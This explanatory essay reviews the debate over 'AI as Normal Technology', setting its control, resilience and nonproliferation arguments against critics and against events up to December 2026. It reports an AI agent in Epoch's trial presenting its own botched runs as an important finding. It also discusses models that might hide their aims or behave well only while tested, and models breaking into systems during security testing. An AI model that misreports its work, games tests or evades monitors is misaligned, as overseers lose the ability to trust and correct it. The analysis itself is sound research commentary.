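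Watters agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that people who predict doom exaggerate what AI can do and ignore society's power to respond. But Watters thinks that calling AI normal places it in a long line of mainstream technologies and implies that science and technology always move towards "progress". Anyone who accepts that story will ask how to adapt to AI and forget to ask who chose it or whether to refuse it.

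Watters relies on the historian David Noble, whose *Forces of Production* examines how corporate and military interests shaped automation in the United States after the Second World War. Noble's main case was the machine tool. Engineers could automate it by recording a skilled machinist's movements, but the industry favoured programs written away from the shop floor, which gave managers more control over the work. Noble argued that this choice reflected who had power, and that it later looked like simple technical progress.

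Part of Watters's criticism does not apply to Narayanan and Kapoor. They reject technological determinism in the essay, and in the guide they deny that "normal" means mundane. In one of his slides, Narayanan tells readers to worry about "unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence". The general claim that AI does not work as advertised was also hard to defend in late 2026, after AI had settled famous open problems in mathematics.

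The point about power is stronger. The language of diffusion implies that adoption is the goal and that anything slowing it is a delay. But a drug trial or a union agreement may be slow because it protects somebody, and calling it a "bottleneck" biases the decision about whether to keep it. Narayanan and Kapoor say more about how a technology spreads than about communities that don't want it.

### The restatement of November 2026

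Two weeks before Watters's talk, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The first of STABL's four theses is that advanced AI is "a transformative general-purpose technology". The second is that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in AI's capabilities will. The third is that institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and the fourth is that making AI models safe is only one of many defences society needs.

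Kapoor and colleagues place this position on a two-by-two chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks. The top left contains those who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues call this view technological determinism and find it among many heads of AI companies and among critics whose main plan for safety is to slow AI down. The bottom right contains people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues put STABL at the top right, with those who take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously. This is the "missing quadrant" of the title, which they say has attracted too little work.

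Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. A determinist says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A sceptic replies that the slow part has always been clinical trials, which take years, rather than drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptic is right but should also ask whether computer simulations or different regulation could make trials faster. In the invented job, this would mean shortening the 20 hours that AI does not affect.

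This answers one of Watters's complaints, because "AI as Normal Technology" doesn't treat progress as automatic. But it strengthens the other, because the paper cites resistance to self-driving cars and bans on legal advice from AI as cases of people obstructing progress to defend the status quo. It says the cars are safer than human drivers, which is a strong argument if safety is the only issue, but a taxi driver might have other concerns.

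They have also become more interested in self-improving AI. The original essay barely mentioned it, and the new organisation will try to measure it. They say they take it seriously because they doubt the usual forecasts and want early warning if their doubts are wrong. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written.

### Whether AI is still "not transformative"

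Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society, though readers sometimes cite them for the view that it will not. In 2025 they compared AI to electricity and predicted "transformative" effects over decades, and in 2026 they made the claim that AI will transform society their first thesis. They have consistently rejected the idea of a sudden transformation directed by the machines themselves.

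The word "normal" has become harder to justify as a result. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan's comments as predicting gradual progress over the next few decades to something very much like AGI, able to replace people in much of their work. If so, the post suggests, even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison. Machines then replaced muscle power and people moved to work that needed brains, but it is less obvious where they would move next. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the related point that slow adoption is evidence about institutions rather than the technology they are adopting, so a change that takes 40 years can still be unprecedented.

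The essay forecast change "over decades", which events could contradict within a few years. The four theses of 2026 give no timescale. The claim that society will change more slowly than AI's capabilities improve is much safer, because it could be true even if AI transformed the world by 2035, provided those capabilities improved fast enough.

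## "AI as Normal Technology": what its authors say about catastrophe

Even if businesses adopt AI slowly, one misused or runaway system could do enormous harm. The second half of *AI as Normal Technology* therefore makes a separate argument about catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they argue that people can keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power and that society can prepare for the failures that happen anyway.

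### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability, which is what it could do, from its power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. Power depends on access as well as capability. For example, an AI system may be able to run a bank's investments, but it has power over the bank's money only if somebody lets it trade.

On this account, AI causes a disaster in two steps. Growing capability gives a system more power, and that power leads to a loss of control. People who fear superintelligence usually doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they focus on alignment, which means getting even an all-powerful system to act as its developers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on preventing the first step.

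The distinction between capability and power is weakest where a capability is itself a way of getting power. A system that was very good at persuading people or breaking into computers might gain power without anyone's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor say control is much easier if they are right that AI will not greatly outdo trained people at persuasion. The evidence on breaking into computers is less reassuring. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that AI models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into real computer systems while companies were testing their security risks in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, so ordinary security might have stopped them, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Even so, the models gained access without any customer deciding to give it to them.

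Narayanan and Kapoor see a limited role for the two methods that discussions of control tend to focus on. One is to train the system to behave well and then trust it. The other is to have a person approve every action, but that person either starts approving everything automatically or loses out to a competitor who skips the check.

"AI as Normal Technology" favours methods that engineers already use elsewhere. Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent order its medicines. The agent can see stock levels but not patients' records, a restriction that security engineers call least privilege. An unusually large order halts the process until somebody looks at it, and staff can cancel any order within a day. An auditor tests the agent beforehand, and a simpler program monitors it in use. These controls can work even if the agent has bad aims, but only if it can't get round them.

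### Accidents and arms races

Narayanan and Kapoor give the companies that build and use AI the main responsibility for preventing accidents. Because companies lose money and customers when accidents happen, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to discourage much carelessness, and they want regulation to deal with the rest. They admit that this might fail if one company became too big. An AI agent that controlled nearly every consumer device could destroy data everywhere before its maker went out of business. They think the concentration of power would then be the bigger problem.

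In an AI arms race, competitors use increasingly powerful systems without enough oversight because the careful ones fall behind. Steamboats, mines, meatpacking and early aviation had similar races. Companies neglected safety while other people suffered the accidents, and regulation ended the races by making companies bear the cost. Self-driving cars suggest that safety can even be a competitive advantage. The comparatively cautious Waymo leads the industry, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and then closed.

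A few car companies are a small sample, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give a counterexample. Social media companies competed to fill their feeds with algorithmic recommendations, and regulators were slow to act. Unlike a car crash, which everybody can see, a particular harm is very hard to trace to an algorithm.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect less of a race between countries, because a country that tolerates unsafe AI will mostly suffer the accidents itself. They point out that nuclear weapons set off an arms race but nuclear power did not. The comparison works only for accidents that stay local. Their argument also leaves out the races that worry people most, since the essay excludes military AI and is mainly about using AI, whereas the leading companies are racing to build it.

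### Misuse

A harmful request often looks innocent. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, which only the user knows. A model that refused every fraudster would have to refuse marketers too. Narayanan and Kapoor think training models to refuse is useful against casual offenders, but conclude that the main defences have to be "downstream" of the model. Against fraudulent email, these include spam filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and training for staff. Such defences developed against human criminals, and they work whether a person or a model wrote the email.

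"AI as Normal Technology" adds that AI helps defenders find and repair flaws in their own systems before anyone attacks. Google has added language models to its tools for testing open-source software. If companies trained their models not to look for such flaws, defenders would lose a valuable tool, while a determined attacker could train another model.

### What "speculative" means

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it may be zero and further research could show whether it is. They don't use the word in its everyday sense of unlikely to happen. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. They argue that a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different because it depends mostly on events that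 nobody can observe yet.

"AI as Normal Technology" compares catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by pursuing something its developers did not intend, to an asteroid that might hit Earth. The argument for catastrophic misalignment relies on assumptions about how future systems will behave, and research could show whether they are true, just as further observation could show whether the asteroid will hit. Its authors want governments to fund this research, but not to restrict AI because of somebody's estimate of the risk, since there are no comparable past events on which to base one. They also hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

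Scott Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, thinks the distinction is incoherent. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Misalignment also depends partly on decisions nobody has made yet, such as how companies will train their AI systems and what they will let those systems control, so it resembles nuclear war as much as the asteroid.

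Alexander also recalls early March 2020, when some people thought a global pandemic was too speculative to worry about because it required unproven assumptions. He argues that people who are very uncertain should not act as if they were sure they were safe. This criticism is only partly fair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who want defences that would also work against a misaligned system. But they also say that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than catastrophe. Anyone who sets priorities on that basis is judging how likely it is that AI is not a normal technology, even if they don't give a number.

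### Resilience and nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to make resilience their main strategy. They take the idea from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who define it as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. In practice it means acting before a shock so that the shock does less damage. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the policies into four groups:

1. Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
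2. Building knowledge and skill, for example by hiring technical experts into government and making AI companies more transparent.
3. Preparing for particular dangers, with early-warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.
4. Spreading AI and control over it, through open models, wide access for defenders and several regulators instead of one.

They hope that people on both sides can accept the first three. They concede that the fourth might make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend pursuing it cautiously. In their later guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that resilience also matters for more diffuse harms, a point they had not made clear before. On a slide for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes of how prepared people are for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

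Nonproliferation tries to keep dangerous capabilities in few hands, for instance through licences or a ban on models that anyone can download. An invented example shows why this appeals to people. If each organisation with a dangerous system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the yearly risk is about 3% with three such organisations and 95% with 300. But if better defences cut each organisation's chance to 0.01%, 300 of them would be about as safe as the original three. The dispute is largely about which can realistically be reduced, the number of organisations or the risk from each.

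Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments can limit the number of organisations that can build capable models. The knowledge needed to build them is already widespread, and training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper, so restrictions would have to become harsher every year. They also think nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If most of the economy relies on one model, a flaw in it affects everybody, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A government that relies on secrecy is also badly prepared if a model leaks.

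To defend against biological weapons, they also prefer to restrict access, but to dangerous materials and equipment instead of AI. An attacker needs those as well as information, and controls on them work whether the information came from a chatbot or a library. Both sides would therefore restrict access to some things, but they disagree about whether to include AI models.

### Thompson's objection

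Thompson (2026) praised the original essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, then asked what would follow if it was wrong. He cited Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gave a 60% chance that AI would be able to improve itself by 2028. Thompson wrote that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He agreed that AI's effects on jobs had been slow so far, but he thought its dangers were abnormal because new abilities can emerge unexpectedly, even to its developers. He concluded that governments would need extraordinary powers to keep dangerous products off the market.

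Kapoor and Narayanan replied two weeks later in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They concede that slow adoption, which delays AI's effects on jobs, doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI. The risk depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

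"AI as Normal Technology" lists three features of an extraordinary intervention. It acts on expected harm before anyone has shown actual harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. An intervention need not have all three, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. The table applies these features to three measures the paper discusses.

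| Measure | Acts on expected harm | Restricts people not responsible | Bypasses normal process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary tests before a model's release | Yes | Little, if companies are free to refuse | Partly, if an executive order sets them up |
| Export controls on AI chips | Yes | Yes, chip makers and foreign buyers | Mostly not, since governments use them routinely |
| A licence for every powerful model | Yes | Yes, developers and ordinary users | Only if the executive imposes it alone |

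Kapoor and Narayanan consider the first measure mild and the second modest. They oppose the third, and fear that nonproliferation would lead to it. Controlling nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. These controls were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no comparable physical bottleneck for AI, and estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best. Advanced chips are something of a bottleneck for training the largest models, but much less of one for running a released model.

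They also point to the 1990s, when the US government restricted the export of encryption software and wanted a way to read private messages. Court rulings and policy changes ended most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. This is a good example of a precaution that could have done lasting damage, but it is less useful as a guide to catastrophe, because nobody thought private messages might end civilisation.

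Thompson did not say exactly which powers he wanted, so Kapoor and Narayanan worked out the likely measures themselves, as they acknowledge. They also admit that a president can restrict a few companies much more easily than the government can carry out their own policy, resilience. That policy requires legislators, agencies, companies and local institutions to work together, and they do not think the US federal government is good at organising this.

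### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Later that year, AI-assisted cyberattacks tested both positions. On 24 November, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a clear increase in such attacks since September. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and, according to CyberScoop, that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

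AI can make a familiar kind of attack more harmful by letting criminals try it on more targets. Suppose 2% of organisations have neglected a well-known flaw. A criminal group that can try ten organisations a week will break into one about every five weeks. If AI lets it try 1,000 a week, it will break into about 20 a week.

These findings support the case for resilience, because the remedy was mostly ordinary maintenance. The attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, so keeping the best models secret would not have stopped them. Thompson's side could answer that fewer open models would have meant fewer attacks.

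Reports from the autumn gave less support to the claim that AI tends to favour defenders. In September, Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could (Martin, 2026). Software makers were repairing flaws at record speed. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than 1,000 flaws in one month. But a repair protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it. Criminals can act without anyone's approval, while hospital staff may first have to test the update and find a time to shut the system down.

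If institutions adopt new technology slowly, as the first half of "AI as Normal Technology" argues, they will adopt new defences slowly too, which is a reason to worry about the second half. Kapoor and Narayanan partly acknowledge this when they say that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk without public investment. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and calls for urgent spending on resilience. The finding that the attacks were not novel may not last either, since the NCSC went on to publish *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) in early December.

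### The withheld cryptographic weaknesses

Anthropic and OpenAI combined nonproliferation and resilience in their response to the cryptographic weaknesses they announced on 5 December. They pursued nonproliferation by telling the US government first, restricting access to the findings and keeping their methods secret. They also pursued resilience by bringing forward their own replacement of the vulnerable cryptography to the first half of 2027, when they will move to newer standards that the weaknesses do not affect. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same change, according to The Record.

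Secrecy helps only if people use the extra time it provides. Suppose a bank needs ten months to replace its cryptography, and somebody else will discover the weakness in six. The bank will be exposed for four months if it starts at once, and for eight if it waits four months to start. If the companies had published everything immediately, the bank would have been exposed for all ten months of the replacement.

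Kapoor and Narayanan can accept this kind of secrecy, because they had already said that restricting access might help in the short run. The companies were withholding particular findings, and no government had to license a whole class of models. But supporters of nonproliferation can point out that the secrecy was useful only because few people had models that could find the same weaknesses. If anyone could have downloaded such a model, criminals might have found them first.

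### When the attacker is not human

The attackers that autumn were people, and resilience works best against people. Alexander argues that ordinary cybersecurity relies on simplifying assumptions: that a company's spam filter is on its side, that a criminal will spend only so much effort on one victim, and that the law still applies to criminals even if some get away for a time. A hostile superintelligence would break all of them. An intelligence agency that expects such determined enemies has good computer security, but it also worries about whether its staff are loyal. For AI, the equivalent of loyalty is alignment. Alexander agrees that controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, because they give people time to find something better.

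Resilience also depends on people being able to recover. Suppose a country has three defences that each stop 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three, and people repair the damage and learn from it. Now suppose the attacker is an AI system that, once it has beaten the first defence, beats each of the others 90% of the time. Its chance of getting past all three is then about 8%. If that gives it permanent control, people won't be able to recover or learn from the failure.

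Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system would have to prove reliable on minor tasks long before anyone gave it enough power to cause a catastrophe. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down. They regard the risk that a cleverer system might hide its aims until it was powerful as an engineering problem. Defenders can examine the inside of a system and use other AI to monitor it, and protections against human attackers would also hinder it.

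This answer is fairly convincing for a hospital or a bank, but less so for the AI companies, which use their newest models in their own research before any customer has tested them. Promoting a model from minor tasks to major ones also gives little protection if the model recognises tests and behaves well until they end.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nonproliferation would not remove the danger, because one leak or mistake at a trusted company would be enough to cause a catastrophe. This is a strong objection to letting a few companies build superintelligence under government supervision. It is a weaker objection to a halt like the one MIRI wants, because nobody would build superintelligence, but a halt would be at least as hard to enforce as nonproliferation.

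"AI as Normal Technology" recommends being ready to change course if AI develops differently from what its authors expect. A government could quickly stop encouraging open models, but it could not recall models people had already downloaded.

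## The joint forecast by the two camps, compared with events up to December 2026

*AI as Normal Technology* advises governments to be ready to change course, which is easier if they know in advance what to look for. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published joint predictions with their best-known opponents, three of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. Most of the predictions concern the years up to 2029, but events had tested several of them by December 2026.

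*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, tells the month-by-month story of a fictional American company called OpenBrain. During 2027 the company's AI agents take over its programming and then its research, and by the end of the year have produced superintelligence. In one ending, the company keeps racing a Chinese rival and its AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down in time and people stay in control. Events in the story happen somewhat sooner than in its authors' median forecasts.

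### Eleven points of agreement

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* grew out of a workshop in July 2025 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. People from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, wrote a first draft of what they agreed on. Narayanan and Kapoor then revised it with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, until it expressed the views of all five.

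Much of the document depends on the term "strong AGI". The group uses it for AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people. Such a system could do virtually everything people do, only faster and more cheaply. The eleven points are, in brief:

1. Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology.
2. Strong AGI that arrived in the near future would not be one.
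3. AI will soon "saturate" most existing benchmarks, meaning that it will match or beat human experts on them.
4. AI may still fail at simple everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade.
5. AI will be at least as important as the internet.
6. Nobody has solved alignment.
7. Today's AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems on its own.
8. Transparency, audits and reporting make AI development safer.
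9. Governments need more expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
11. A secret "intelligence explosion" would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

Some of these agreements hide differences of degree. Everyone in the group thinks that benchmark scores overstate how useful AI is, but Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen treat a few benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think that most benchmarks do not measure the skill they are supposed to measure. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They would rely mainly on methods other than alignment to control AI, but Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect those methods to fail as AI becomes superhuman.

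### Whether a laboratory can build strong AGI

The main dispute is about how anyone could build strong AGI. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect progress to speed up dramatically once AI has fully automated AI research, because each improved system will help design the next. Most of this could happen inside one company. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a company can produce strong AGI in the laboratory, for example by making language models larger. They see generality as a property of a system and its environment together. A system would have to become general by working in the world and learning from the results, and the world would limit the pace.

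An AI system meant to manage building sites could absorb every engineering textbook in a week. But to learn which suppliers deliver late, or how a crew reacts to a change of plan, it would have to manage some sites, and each might take a year. If most valuable skills are like this, strong AGI will arrive slowly, however good its designers are.

A reader who commented on the document objected that feedback from the world need not be slow, since companies already collect it from vast numbers of users and sensors, and the system could manage a thousand building sites at once. AI research is also one of the jobs where slow feedback matters least, because a laboratory can test many training ideas on its own computers within days. In *AI 2027*, AI has to automate only that job first. So the argument about feedback gives a good reason to doubt that an automated AI researcher could quickly do everything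 else, but a weaker reason to doubt that a laboratory could build one.

Events could refute Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology view. They accept that it will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. A more gradual route to strong AGI could still be compatible with it.

### The predictions so far

| Prediction | Applies to | Position in December 2026 | Result |
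|---|---|---|---|
| AI could saturate the main existing benchmarks | 2027 or 2028 | Best score on Humanity's Last Exam up from 8% to 74% in under two years | On course; both camps expected it |
| AI will not independently discover new science | Early 2029 | AI has settled several famous problems in mathematics | Wrong if mathematics counts |
| People will still do most jobs | Early 2029 | US unemployment is 4.0% | Holding; both camps can accept it |
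| AI may still fail at simple everyday tasks | End of 2029 | Little direct evidence, but agents fail most freelance projects | Holding; both camps can accept it |
| AI will speed up AI research, but not dramatically | Until strong AGI | One company is improving its models about twice as fast as before | In doubt; favours *AI 2027* |
| AI will not work alone for long periods | Until strong AGI | Agents carried out research projects over six days, but badly | Partly wrong; each camp can claim some of it |
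| Strong AGI will probably not have arrived | Before 2029 | It has not, but the *AI 2027* authors now expect something close to it sooner | Open |

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, they reported that the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable could use tools, which probably explains part of the gain. The score rose about three points a month on average. At that rate it would pass 90% in spring 2027, though progress often slows near the top of a test.

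Both camps predicted this result and disagree only about what it means, so it does not favour either one. It makes their disagreement harder to settle, because a test that every good model passes cannot show which model is better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the AI testing organisation METR, that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

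AI systems have more room to improve on newer tests. The College Fix describes one from Berkeley, Agents' Last Exam, which has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations. Every agent the researchers tested, including Claude Fable 5, scored 0% on the hardest tier. The prediction was about benchmarks that existed in 2025, so this result does not count against it.

### Whether mathematics counts as science

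The group expected that AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. OpenAI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, and by July someone using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Proofs of VP ≠ VNP followed in November, as did a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, on 4 December.

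The best argument for leaving mathematics out is that it needs no experiments. A proof contains everything needed to check it, and a program such as Lean can do the checking. A new theory of a disease may need years of laboratory work and trials, and the results may be ambiguous. In their November 2026 restatement, Kapoor and colleagues describe "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Most of the year's mathematical results come from tasks of the first kind.

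One could also argue that AI did not do this work "independently", because people selected at least some of the problems and outside mathematicians verified the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. But doctoral students get credit for solving problems their supervisors suggest, and all scientists rely on others to check their work.

Neither defence is very convincing, because the document made no exception for mathematics and did not say how much help would disqualify a discovery. Work in physics is also starting to make the distinction between mathematics and the other sciences less clear. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. The prediction failed more than two years before its deadline on the ordinary meaning of its words, though it still holds on a stricter meaning in which AI must choose the question,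 design the experiments and recognise a sound answer.

Both camps made the prediction, so both were wrong if it failed. A failure would count less against the *AI 2027* camp, who agreed with this part of the document "only barely" and whose own story has AI doing original research in 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the results and keep their main claim, that AI's effects depend on how fast people and institutions take it up. But they can no longer cite AI's weakness at original mathematics as a reason to expect slow progress.

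### Jobs and growth

The document's prediction that people would still do most jobs in early 2029 looks likely to hold so far, though more than two years remain. HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* that U.S. unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled. Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is a little over 0.1% of the country's roughly 160 million jobs, spread over more than three years. Goldman also estimated that data centres had raised construction employment 319,000 jobs above trend.

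The effect on growth is also small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published on 9 November 2026, the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3% so far. Most of the money went on imports, which do not add to GDP. Including the effect of the stock market boom raises the estimate to about 0.6%. Furman called the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large".

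These figures measure what companies spend on AI and how rich investors feel, and they include very little of what AI does in use. A country that built data centres and never used them would show some of the same growth. The figures therefore support Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that productivity gains will take time, but they do not count against *AI 2027*, which predicted that the economy would look fairly normal until AI had automated AI research.

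AI companies' sales are a more direct sign that people find AI useful. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, its author put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $60 billion a year. He thought this extraordinarily high for such a young technology but low for models as capable as their benchmark scores suggest, so both camps could cite his view.

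AI can also do more paid work than before, but it has not yet displaced many workers. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the results. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index first appeared. Fable 5 later succeeded on 15.8%, still failing about five projects in six.

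These projects are much harder than booking a flight to Paris, the document's example of something AI might still get badly wrong in 2029. The evidence on simple errors may be starting to count against the prediction. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He finds important gaps in its abilities, but says they are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs, so it is much less demanding than the document's definition of strong AGI.

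### How much AI research AI can do

The sudden leap to superintelligence in *AI 2027* depends on AI taking over AI research, so the future of that research matters more to the dispute than the unemployment rate. By late 2026 there was substantial evidence on both sides.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development is done by AI. The index uses a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, similar to the levels for self-driving cars. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but it did none of the work entirely on its own.

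For the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages. Claude investigated how staff had carried them out, and a separate Claude model judged the level of automation. Anthropic was therefore rating its product with that same product, and a generous rating would support its claims about Claude's abilities, although it would also give regulators a reason to worry. The change since February is more informative than the level itself, if Anthropic measured both months the same way.

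METR made a more independent estimate, without taking payment from Anthropic. Its staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

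The central estimate is that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as measured on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Progress has therefore probably sped up, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

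The result favours *AI 2027*. The joint document expected that when AI automated part of AI research, another part would become the bottleneck, and overall progress would accelerate "but not dramatically so". Whether twice as fast is dramatic is partly a matter of judgement, but a company that sustains that pace makes two years of progress, at the old rate, every year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR as having observed no bottleneck that would prevent a further increase.

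Narayanan and Kapoor have a good reply, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where they have always expected AI to improve quickly. They question whether such progress turns into the ability to do research. Even if METR's number is exactly right, it may be weak evidence about strong AGI.

Kapoor and Narayanan helped to test research ability directly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training or looked them up. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra money for computing and full access to the web. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference, which researchers who wrote the original paper then graded.

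The graders rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had started well, surveying the literature, proposing hypotheses close to the human authors' early ideas, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

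Twelve of the study's co-authors made predictions before seeing the results. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections did not surprise most of them, but the agents' engineering did. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about it had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, but the agents overcame every obstacle except one bug in the software that ran them.

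Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the researchers also had a public position to defend, although the team included people from outside Princeton and a repeat of one experiment with an OpenAI model produced much the same failures. A larger problem is that the main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic had released several stronger models by November. Kirgis and colleagues also say they do not know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research. That progress might come mostly from improving measurable results step by step, which agents already do well.

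Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried newer models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment with a limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

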